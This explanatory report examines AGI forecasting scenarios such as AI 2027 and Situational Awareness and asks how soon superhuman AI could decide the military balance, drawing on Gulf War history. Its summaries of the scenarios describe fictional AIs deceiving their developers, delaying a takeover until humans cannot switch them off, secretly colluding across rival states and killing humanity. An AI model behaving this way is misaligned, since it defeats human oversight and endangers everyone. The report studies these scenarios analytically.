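# When AGI scenarios expect superhuman AI to decide the military balance, and how well their dates hold up

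## The scenarios and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a skilled human, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Since 2024 several researchers, including former OpenAI employees, have published detailed scenarios in which AGI arrives between about 2027 and 2030 and superintelligence follows within months or a few years. In the best known of these, the country that leads in AI soon gains military dominance over every other country, including those with nuclear weapons.

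When such an AI will exist is a separate question from how long it would then take to change the military balance. That delay depends on things that have little to do with computing, such as test ranges, shipyards, the habits of navies and what the rival does in the meantime.

### What kind of forecast a scenario is

A scenario is a narrative of one possible future, detailed enough to show how each event leads to the next. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, ranging from slow progress with little disruption to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office wrote them so that officials could test policies against very different conditions, and it did not estimate how likely each one is.

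A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a given date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Readers can measure a forecaster's accuracy over many such forecasts. But such a forecast doesn't cover what the AI would do next or which state would benefit.

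Each step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Military dominance comes near the end of the AGI scenarios, so any forecast of it includes the uncertainty of every earlier step.

### The main texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that this advantage would hold even against nuclear forces. He writes as an advocate who wants the United States to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security, protect the laboratories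 against Chinese theft, and build a lead long enough to slow down for safety when it has to. That gives him a reason to put the stakes strongly, although he grants that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow things down.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed of the scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, partly to write a sequel to a 2021 blog post in which he had foreseen broad controls on AI chip exports and $100 million training runs. He and his co-authors wrote the new scenario one period at a time, then discarded their first version and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, structured games in which people play governments or companies in an imagined crisis. Unlike the British government's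 narratives, *AI 2027* has "predictive accuracy" as its stated goal.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI to automate AI research, China steals one of its models, and OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their AI has been deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the US government deploys the AI throughout its armed forces and rapidly builds robots, until the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and produces a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee then makes a deal with China's weaker AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors conclude from the exercise that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military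 advantage, and that its rivals will have to choose between war, a deal and effective surrender.

The year in the title was the mode of the team's forecasts, meaning the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, fell later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote much of the text, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one in five chance that reality would move at least as fast. The scenario is specific enough for people to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. But Lifland and colleagues calculated, from estimates by the independent evaluator METR, that by November 2026 AI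 was already speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount that *AI 2027* placed five months later. This grading covers only the capability of AI systems and does not test the scenario's military predictions.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in early 2025, and Alexander names him among the people who attempted a concrete scenario before *AI 2027*. In Clymer's story, the AI takes power, so the scenario bears on the balance between states only indirectly, by raising the question of how fast any actor, human or not, could turn superior intelligence into physical power.

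In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different type of scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. In it, Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors recommend what governments should do, with superintelligence held back from 2030 to 2040. The centerpiece is an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, move them to data centers that each side can audit, and pause AI development for years at around the level of top human experts. They would also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones. Governments usually create such zones to speed up industry by relaxing rules on building, labor or trade, but in *Plan A* the zones also keep growth where both sides can watch it, since a country whose economy grew much faster could eventually overpower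 the other. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, defends the format by arguing that a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked it through in concrete detail. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of military dominance, which are easy to accept in the abstract but run into difficulties once someone has to build the weapons.

### Intelligence explosions and decisive advantages

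An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors divide it into four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human programmer in AI research, but works faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard at every cognitive task in AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at that research, and superintelligence has that advantage at every cognitive task. The first three milestones concern only AI research, so an AI could reach them without having shown any skill at designing a submarine or a missile.

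Even in software, adding labor does not speed up progress proportionally. *AI 2027* describes a stage at which OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster than normal. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because other parts of the research hold it back and extra coding labor brings diminishing returns. The same problem seems likely to be worse in weapons development, where more labor does not shorten a sea trial.

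A decisive advantage is a military lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, at acceptable cost. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" and includes economic dominance in it. The paper also describes the argument that AI will lead to such an advantage, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI automates its own research, any gap between the leader and the others grows, because the better AI also improves faster. The leader then applies its AI to weapons, defenses against nuclear attack and the automation of industry. Finally, it uses threats or force to stop every other AI program. The doctrine assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI. People who expect humans to lose control often agree with the doctrine about the speed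 of events but disagree about who ends up in power, which is roughly the position of the race ending in *AI 2027*.

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage hard to obtain. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and as long as it does, an attacker cannot expect to win without unacceptable losses. A counterforce strike tries to prevent that retaliation by destroying the rival's nuclear weapons. The blogger pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* explains that such a strike would have to destroy almost all of the rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines to succeed. Cyber disarmament would instead disable a rival's weapons or command systems through computer attack. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make such attacks feasible, but whether nuclear deterrence could fail in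 this way is the most contested technical point in the debate.

### From a capability to a fielded force

The scenarios that end in military dominance rely on a common chain of events. An AI capability comes to exist, engineers or the AI itself use it to design weapons, factories build the weapons, armed forces adopt them, and the rival fails to respond in time. Two dates mark the ends of the part that the leader controls. The capability date is the date on which an AI able to design or run a military system exists. The fielding date is the date on which armed forces hold that system in useful numbers and can operate it. If the steps follow one another, the relation is a simple sum:

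fielding date = capability date + time to design and test + time to produce + time to adopt

In an invented example, an AI becomes able in January 2028 to design an undersea drone that finds and follows nuclear missile submarines. The designers need to know how the drone's sensors perform in real water against real submarines, so they spend 18 months building prototypes and running trials. Factories then need a year to make a thousand drones, including their batteries, hulls and sensors. The navy needs another six months to place the drones, connect them to its command system and train the people who will act on their reports. The fielding date is January 2031, three years after the capability date. A superintelligence might shorten every one of these steps, but none of them can take zero time. A rival that learned of the drone at the first sea trials would have perhaps two years to move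 its submarines into defended waters, deploy decoys or put more of its warheads on land.

The sum is a rough guide. Steps can overlap, such as when a government builds the factory during the trials, which saves time but risks tooling up for a drone that does not work. Production also depends heavily on doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or ten years if output doubles every year and 20 months if it doubles every two months. Much of the disagreement about military dates is about which of those doubling times is closer to the truth for robots and the factories that make them.

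Some proposed routes to dominance skip some of the steps between building superhuman AI and gaining a military advantage. In *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down an opponent's military by hacking, which requires no factories, before anyone had deployed them widely. If he is right, superhuman AI could decide the military balance very soon after it is developed. But if cyberattacks alone cannot disarm a nuclear power, the leader would need large amounts of hardware, and all the delays in those steps would still apply.

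The rival's position matters as much as the leader's speed. If the rival's AI is two months behind and the rival develops the same weapon at the same pace, the leader has the weapon to itself for two months, however fast both sides work. A rival that manufactures faster could shorten or eliminate that lead. Aschenbrenner thinks China could outbuild the United States in electric power and data centers, and this strength probably extends to weapons beyond drones. The rival may also act before the leader has the weapon. Strategists in *AI 2027* discuss action against Taiwan and attacks on data centers long before anyone fields a decisive weapon.

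These scenarios also expect armed forces to be slow to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon begins buying more AI services from OpenBrain, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay their integration. The Government Office for Science expects barriers to adoption in all its scenarios, including those where national-security pressure pushes adoption along.

Each link in the chain needs a different kind of evidence. Probability forecasts and measurements of AI progress bear on the capability date. Histories of earlier weapons programs and technical studies of what it would take to find submarines or destroy mobile launchers bear on design and testing. The record of cyber operations shows how much damage software can do without new hardware. Production forecasts can be checked against factory output and past industrial mobilizations, and adoption forecasts against the experience of armed forces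 with drones and AI tools. The rival's response is the hardest link to study because no country has yet had to respond to a superintelligence. The available evidence is what the United States and China have done so far, what players do in tabletop exercises, and the judgment of defense analysts.

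## What the scenarios say will happen, and when

Anyone who writes a dated scenario has to decide how long each step takes, including steps that nobody has studied closely. The dates are therefore much better evidence of what the writers assume about weapons, factories and governments than of how long the steps would really take. A few of the military dates rest on a single sentence or footnote.

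### The military dates in *AI 2027*

The story in *AI 2027* has a single line until October 2027. By then OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4, the latest in the company's numbered series of models, is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. These are the events in the story that bear on the military balance:

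| Date in the story | Ending | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Both | The Pentagon buys more from OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research |
| February 2027 | Both | Officials take a strong interest in the hacking ability of Agent-2; China steals the model |
| August 2027 | Both | Defense officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence; the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers |
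| December 2027 | Race | Superintelligence arrives |
| December 2027 | Slowdown | The United States and China reach a deadlock in cyberwarfare |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Both countries announce special economic zones for building robots |
| April 2028 | Slowdown | Superintelligence arrives |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | A robot army exists, much smaller than human armies but more advanced |
| Mid-2028 | Slowdown | Planners expect output of a million robots a month |
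| July 2028 | Slowdown | The American and Chinese AIs strike a deal, and both governments accept a treaty |
| 2028 | Race | Agent-5 promises the US military new weapons, in a sentence that ends "within a few months" |
| End of 2028 | Race | The zones produce a million robots a month |
| 2029 | Race | Both countries hold new weapons in quantity, then agree to end the buildup |
| About 2030 | Slowdown | A drone-assisted coup topples China's government |
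| Mid-2030 | Race | The AI kills almost all humans with biological weapons |

Some of the 2027 entries describe worries, not events. Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which the Pentagon considers a critical advantage. By August, officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and no one in the story finds out. In 2028 Agent-5 warns American commanders that China is preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. But Agent-5 is deceptive and wants the military to deploy it faster, so its warning is weak evidence about whether such a strike would work.

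Agent-5 promises weapons "capable of resisting whatever China can produce within a few months". "Within a few months" could describe how soon the American weapons will be ready or how much China could build in that time, and neither reading gives a date for fielding them. The next military milestone is in 2029, when both countries are "bristling with new weapons", which implies they were fielded roughly one to two years after superintelligence.

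A footnote in *AI 2027* suggests what the weapons might be. "Perhaps a few thousand" undersea drones would be enough to find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. Spies would smuggle small autonomous drones into the rival's territory and launch them at data centers and bases from a few kilometers away. Copies of Agent-5 would also analyze intelligence, advise commanders and run espionage. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the list very incomplete. Only the undersea drones directly threaten a rival's second-strike capability, and the scenario gives no date for their trials or deployment.

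The robot dates in the two endings are hard to reconcile. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the zones reach a million robots a month about a year later. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives four months later, yet planners expect the same output by mid-2028, only two or three months after that. This is partly because the slowdown buildup starts in February 2028, under an AI called Safer-3 that already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. OpenBrain starts converting a tenth of America's car factories, which would yield about 100,000 robots a month. But the race ending has a more capable AI at an earlier date and still reaches a million robots a month about half a year later. The two dates probably do not come from one model of production.

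Hacking matters less than officials expect. After the theft of Agent-2, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40 percent of China's AI computing power is in a guarded development zone without outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. In the slowdown ending, American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December 2027, partly because it has to check its training data repeatedly for tampering. They slow it by 40 percent in February 2028, when hundreds of thousands of AI agents are looking for ways to disrupt the zone's chip supply, staff and electricity. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also cite an older theory paper, which they read as predicting that cyber defense will eventually gain the upper hand as AI improves. No American cyberattack disables China's armed forces or its nuclear command in either ending.

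### Neither ending contains a decisive war

In the race ending, China's AI is three months behind in November 2027 and mildly superhuman by early 2028. Both countries therefore get the new weapons, which include interceptors for intercontinental missiles and missiles that are harder to intercept, so neither side's position is obviously better than before. The two AIs then propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would serve everyone. The governments agree, but the deal is really a compromise between two AIs that care about neither country, and Consensus-1 kills their populations the following year.

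The slowdown ending does leave the United States dominant, but through a betrayal by China's AI rather than through weapons good enough to defeat a nuclear power. The AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to work against its own government in return for a share of the resources in space, and it and the American AI hide the real terms inside a public peace treaty. Around 2030 protests break out in China, DeepCent-2 sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections and then to a world government under American control. This outcome depends on China's leaders not noticing that their AI is disloyal.

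*AI 2027* has no worked example of the leading country gaining a decisive military advantage by default. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, argues for that claim directly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and says that the first country to get it would have a strong incentive to use it right away, perhaps to change a rival's regime without bloodshed, while a country expecting to be second would have a strong incentive to prevent that. If the United States were about to reach superintelligence three months ahead of China, China might consider attacking American data centers. He adds that the danger could also produce a deal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American President chooses a strategy of outright victory in February 2028 while China makes vague threats of war, but five months later the two countries have a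 treaty.

### Dates in the other scenarios

Aschenbrenner gives fewer dates and wider ranges. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that a simple extrapolation puts AI at or above the level of the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. Superintelligence could then follow in less than a year. He also describes a slower scenario, in which the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate, a tenfold speedup of research comes by 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

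Situational Awareness is much less definite about the military consequences. It argues that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of only months might be decisive, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. Besides hacking, the side in the lead could use new biological weapons or swarms of small drones that threaten the rival's officials and their families, though someone would have to manufacture both.

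Aschenbrenner's longer estimate, a lead of one to three years, depends on the pace of weapons research. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade, and he thinks the coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 was 20 to 30 years ahead. At ten times the normal speed, 20 to 30 years of progress takes two to three years, which fits the estimate. But this arithmetic covers only invention, whereas the coalition's forces already had their weapons and knew how to use them. Aschenbrenner allows "a few years of delay" for robots, because physical tests are slower than simulated ones and somebody has to build the first robots before robots can build factories.

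He dates superintelligence to between late 2028 and 2030. Adding one to three years gives military dominance between late 2029 and 2033. He does not make this calculation himself, but he does assume a gap. He warns that rivals will want to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader has turned superintelligence into missile defenses or drone swarms, which makes sense only if superintelligence exists for some time before the physical advantage does.

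Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in early 2025. Counted from then, the two years end in early 2027. They include both the AI's development and its seizure of power, so the time from superhuman AI to takeover must be shorter than two years.

*AI 2040: Plan A* deliberately puts superintelligence in 2040. Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that even at this slower pace, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and 8 percent of people in the United States have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan gives no date for military dominance because the deal it proposes is partly meant to prevent it.

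### From superintelligence to dominance

The scenarios use different endpoints, so the intervals are only roughly comparable.

| Scenario | Superintelligence | Outcome closest to military dominance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | December 2027 | By late 2029 the AI could overpower all humans; it attacks in mid-2030 | About 2 years; 2.5 years to the attack |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | April 2028 | Treaty in July 2028; China's government falls around 2030 | 3 months to the treaty; about 2 years to the coup |
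| Situational Awareness, hacking | Late 2028 to 2030 | Hacking disables armed forces that lack superintelligence | Months at most |
| Situational Awareness, new weapons | Late 2028 to 2030 | Older armed forces are "hopelessly outclassed" | One to three years |
| Clymer | By early 2027 | An AI takes power | Less than 2 years |
| *Plan A* | 2040 | None | None |

The two-year interval in the race ending is partly due to Agent-5 choosing to wait. It could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but humans could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical power, so it prefers to wait until it is certain to win. By that month it already has most of the political influence it needs, gained as a trusted adviser before any new weapon exists. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of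 keeping control. The interval is close to zero if dominance means control over governments, and about two years if it means the ability to defeat every army on Earth.

For a contest between states the second meaning matters more, and two years is a tight schedule for designing, testing, producing and adopting new weapons. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 estimates that aggressive use of AI in the economy and the military could advance civilization by decades "in a year or two". This is close to Aschenbrenner's pace, but the agreement adds little confidence because both estimates rest on the same argument, that very large numbers of fast AI researchers would produce very fast technological progress. None of these forecasts is based on how long particular tests or production lines would take.

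The size of the gap between the leader and its rival explains much of the remaining disagreement. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, hacking works against a military that has no superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, China has a stolen model, a protected data center and an AI only months behind, so hacking only slows its research. A forecast of a short interval is much easier to defend if the rival is years behind.

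### How *AI 2027* was made

Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished the race ending first, writing what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the October 2027 committee vote and wrote the slowdown ending, which describes what would most likely leave humans in control from that point. The slowdown dates, including superintelligence in April 2028 and the deal in July, are therefore weaker evidence of what they expect than the race ending's dates.

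*AI 2027* cites the team's separate research papers on computing power, timelines, the speed of the intelligence explosion, AI goals and security, but there is none on weapons or military adoption. A short box on robot production compares a future robot economy with wartime factory conversion, car plants that produce their own weight in cars in under a year, and fast-breeding insects. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The description of this group does not mention specialists in weapons or manufacturing, although some may have taken part.

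The 25 or so tabletop exercises are useful for some purposes. A player who has to act for China in a given month, knowing what the Americans have just done, will often find a response that an author working alone would miss, and a plan that depends on the rival doing nothing soon fails. Kokotajlo and his co-authors report that the exercises forced them to be far more concrete than people usually are on this subject, and they compare the scenario to the US military's war games of a conflict over Taiwan.

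The exercises can support a claim about how people might behave if one side had a decisive weapon, but not a claim that the weapon would exist by 2029. Whoever runs an exercise has to decide whether, for example, a drone can find a submarine, and the result reflects that decision. The 25 exercises also aren't independent observations, because the same team designed them around similar ideas about how fast AI would improve.

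This detail at least makes the story easy to criticize. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ask readers to write rival scenarios that start where they think the story goes wrong.

They also acknowledge that the later parts are uncertain. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, they had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development. During that year, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to exceeding all humans at all tasks, and they think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace it would take five years, and superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Every military event after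 the committee vote falls in this part of the scenario.

### How the predictions have scored so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable quantity, they estimated how fast real progress was as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Combining the categories gave 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method, summarized as 65 percent. The figure rose to 75 percent in July after a preliminary look at newer data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

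Individual predictions varied widely around that average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best system reached 74.5 percent. The leading company's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, and it did so in October. On one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a central forecast from the team's model, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

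These results include no predictions about the military or robots, because the chapters on 2025 contained none. The closest thing to an industrial prediction was the growth of computing power, which was mostly on schedule, with a possible exception for the largest single training run. In the story, the Pentagon's larger contracts come in late 2026, and the first large fleets of robots, built by companies such as Tesla, come by 2027. The claims about factories that make a million robots a month cannot be scored until 2028. The team's good record on benchmarks and revenue is some reason to take its view of AI seriously, but not a reason to trust its dates for weapons.

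### How the authors' own forecasts have moved

When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised the underlying forecast and moved the median a year and a half later, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility. By February 2026, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected the step from there to superintelligence to take about one year and Lifland expected about two, compared with nine months in the scenario.

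The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update then moved the dates closer. By August the medians for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The ranges around them were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that automated coding would arrive before June 2027 and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive before October 2070. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible.

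One of the methods behind the August forecasts is simple enough to reproduce. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- present uplift of 2, so uplift minus 1 equals 1
- uplift of 20 at full automation, so uplift minus 1 equals 19
- a doubling time of 5 months

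Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he combined several methods. The inputs are debatable, and much of the evidence comes from surveys in which employees estimated their own speedup. But this step has a quantity to measure and a trend to extend, while nobody has a comparable series for the step from superintelligence to a fielded weapon.

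The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and had guessed that roughly 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that factor by November at less than 4 percent. All of these forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

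The team's simpler extrapolations for this milestone range from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the scenario's date is August 2027. After moving later and then earlier again, the team's forecast is therefore close to its original one. How much weight this deserves depends heavily on the METR estimate, which covers one company and ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The scenario predicted the effect of AI on AI research, and METR only guessed at that share of the speedup, so the conclusion that progress is ahead of the scenario is tentative.

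These revisions change the expected date of superintelligence but do not test what the scenario says will follow. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027 and the race ending's two-year interval held, an AI could overpower any army by late 2029. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in about mid-2029 and the same interval would end in mid-2031. This calculation keeps the interval fixed only because there is no evidence for revising it. Slower AI progress might shorten the interval by giving governments more time to prepare factories, or remove the advantage altogether by giving a rival more time to catch up.

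### Scenario sets that include slow paths

Both endings of *AI 2027* are fast. The branches divide after OpenBrain already has an AI better than any human at AI research, and the slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. The branches explore who controls the AI. The authors consider it likely enough that such an AI takes another ten years to include that possibility in their probability forecasts, as Lifland's range to 2070 shows, but the story leaves it out.

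An official who plans with all five of the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has to prepare for 2030 both with and without superhuman AI. The scenarios come without probabilities, so the official can't use them to decide which case to spend money on. *Plan A* describes a different kind of slow path, which governments have to agree to and enforce. Its date of 2040 no longer holds if they fail to reach an agreement or if one of them breaks it.

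## Historical comparisons between AI leads and past military dominance

No war has yet involved superintelligence, so scenario writers argue partly from history. Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares it to the Spanish lead over the Aztecs, and Scott Alexander compares it to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

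Comparisons like these can blur three questions: how large the winner's lead was, how long the winner took to turn it into forces that could fight, and whether the loser could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. They are mostly about the size of the lead, but the time it took to build the forces matters more for dating a change in the military balance.

### The Gulf War and the age of the winning weapons

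Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's in the 1991 Gulf War. He argues that technology must explain the coalition's overwhelming win, because Iraq had about as many troops, tanks and guns, or more, and had had time to dig in. He concludes that a short lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive if it opened a gap of similar size.

The coalition's lopsided victory in the 1991 Gulf War is not in dispute. Aschenbrenner gives 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. *Victory Misunderstood*, by the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), counts 240 killed out of 795,000 coalition troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Biddle's count is probably lower because it leaves out accidents.

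Prewar forecasts also support Aschenbrenner's case. According to Biddle, the best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten. Good analysts using accepted methods badly underestimated the coalition, and analysts today could underestimate AI in the same way.

The premise about numbers is weaker. Biddle finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis across the theater, although in several of the main battles the two sides were about equal or the Iraqis had more.

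The size of the lead depends on which weapons one compares. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, entered service in the early 1970s, about a dozen years before the American M1A1. Many of Iraq's other tanks were much older. The gap was probably widest in the air, where American crews flew more than 85 percent of the sorties. According to War on the Rocks, the United States also supplied all or almost all of the coalition's stealth aircraft and cruise missiles.

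None of this equipment was newly developed. The United States funded a stealth demonstrator in 1976, had a stealth attack aircraft ready for operations in 1983 and first used it in a large war in 1991. By then its crews had trained on it for years. The coalition also needed time to move its forces to the Gulf. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the bombing began five and a half months later, and ground troops attacked after more than five weeks of bombing. Iraq did not attack the Saudi ports while the coalition's forces were arriving. The 100-hour ground war that Aschenbrenner cites therefore came almost seven months after the invasion and about 15 years after work on the stealth aircraft began.

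### Iraqi mistakes

Biddle doubts that technology alone explains the result. Most tank crews in the two US Marine divisions fought in M60A1s from the 1960s, which lacked the M1A1's thermal sights and advanced armor. Yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, though their opponents included Iraqi heavy divisions that fought back. And at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly trained American force that played the enemy with simulated T-72s.

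Biddle argues that the outcome required advanced weapons, a skilled attacker and a defender who made serious mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The sand barely slowed a modern tank round, and on flat desert it let the Americans spot each tank from thousands of meters away. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so some were probably in air raid shelters when the American tanks opened fire.

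Biddle tested this explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry force with 68 armored vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade on February 26, 1991. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the US government, had helped to build a computer simulation of the battle that reconstructed it vehicle by vehicle. Analysts could change one condition and run the battle again.

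| Conditions in the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay exposed | About 2 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
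| Americans advance in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

The Americans won with almost no losses if the Iraqis made either of the two mistakes, but took very heavy losses with the same technology if the Iraqis made neither. Biddle concludes that better weapons mainly make mistakes more damaging. They widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but change much less between armies of equal skill.

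The figure of almost 50 needs care because the simulated Iraqis performed to American standards in everything except the mistakes Biddle built in. The second row of the table therefore describes American-quality troops using Iraqi equipment, a much better army than one that has only learned to dig in.

In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) describes and rebuts three replies to his work published that year. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough alone. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the coalition's better picture of the battlefield, which they called situation awareness, explained more. They also objected that Biddle had drawn a general theory from a simulation of one short battle. He answered that the simulation took up eight of his 40 pages.

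Biddle's exchange with Press matters most here. To show that skill was enough, Press cites a battle at the Burqan oil field, where poorly equipped Marines beat back an Iraqi attack. Biddle points out that the Marines were mostly defending, which normally brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. To show that technology was enough, Press cites the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at short range and still lost badly. Biddle answers that those Iraqis weren't skilled. At least 76 T-72s scored only between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, yet they still knocked out four M1A1s.

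Biddle better explains why so few coalition soldiers died, but Press asked why the coalition won so easily, which is closer to the question the AI scenarios raise. An advantage can be decisive without keeping losses to a record low, as long as they are acceptable. If ten times as many coalition soldiers had died, about 2,400, the coalition would almost certainly still have driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Biddle's analysis shows that the result against Iraq is a poor guide to a war against a more competent army, but it doesn't show that a large technological lead is worth little.

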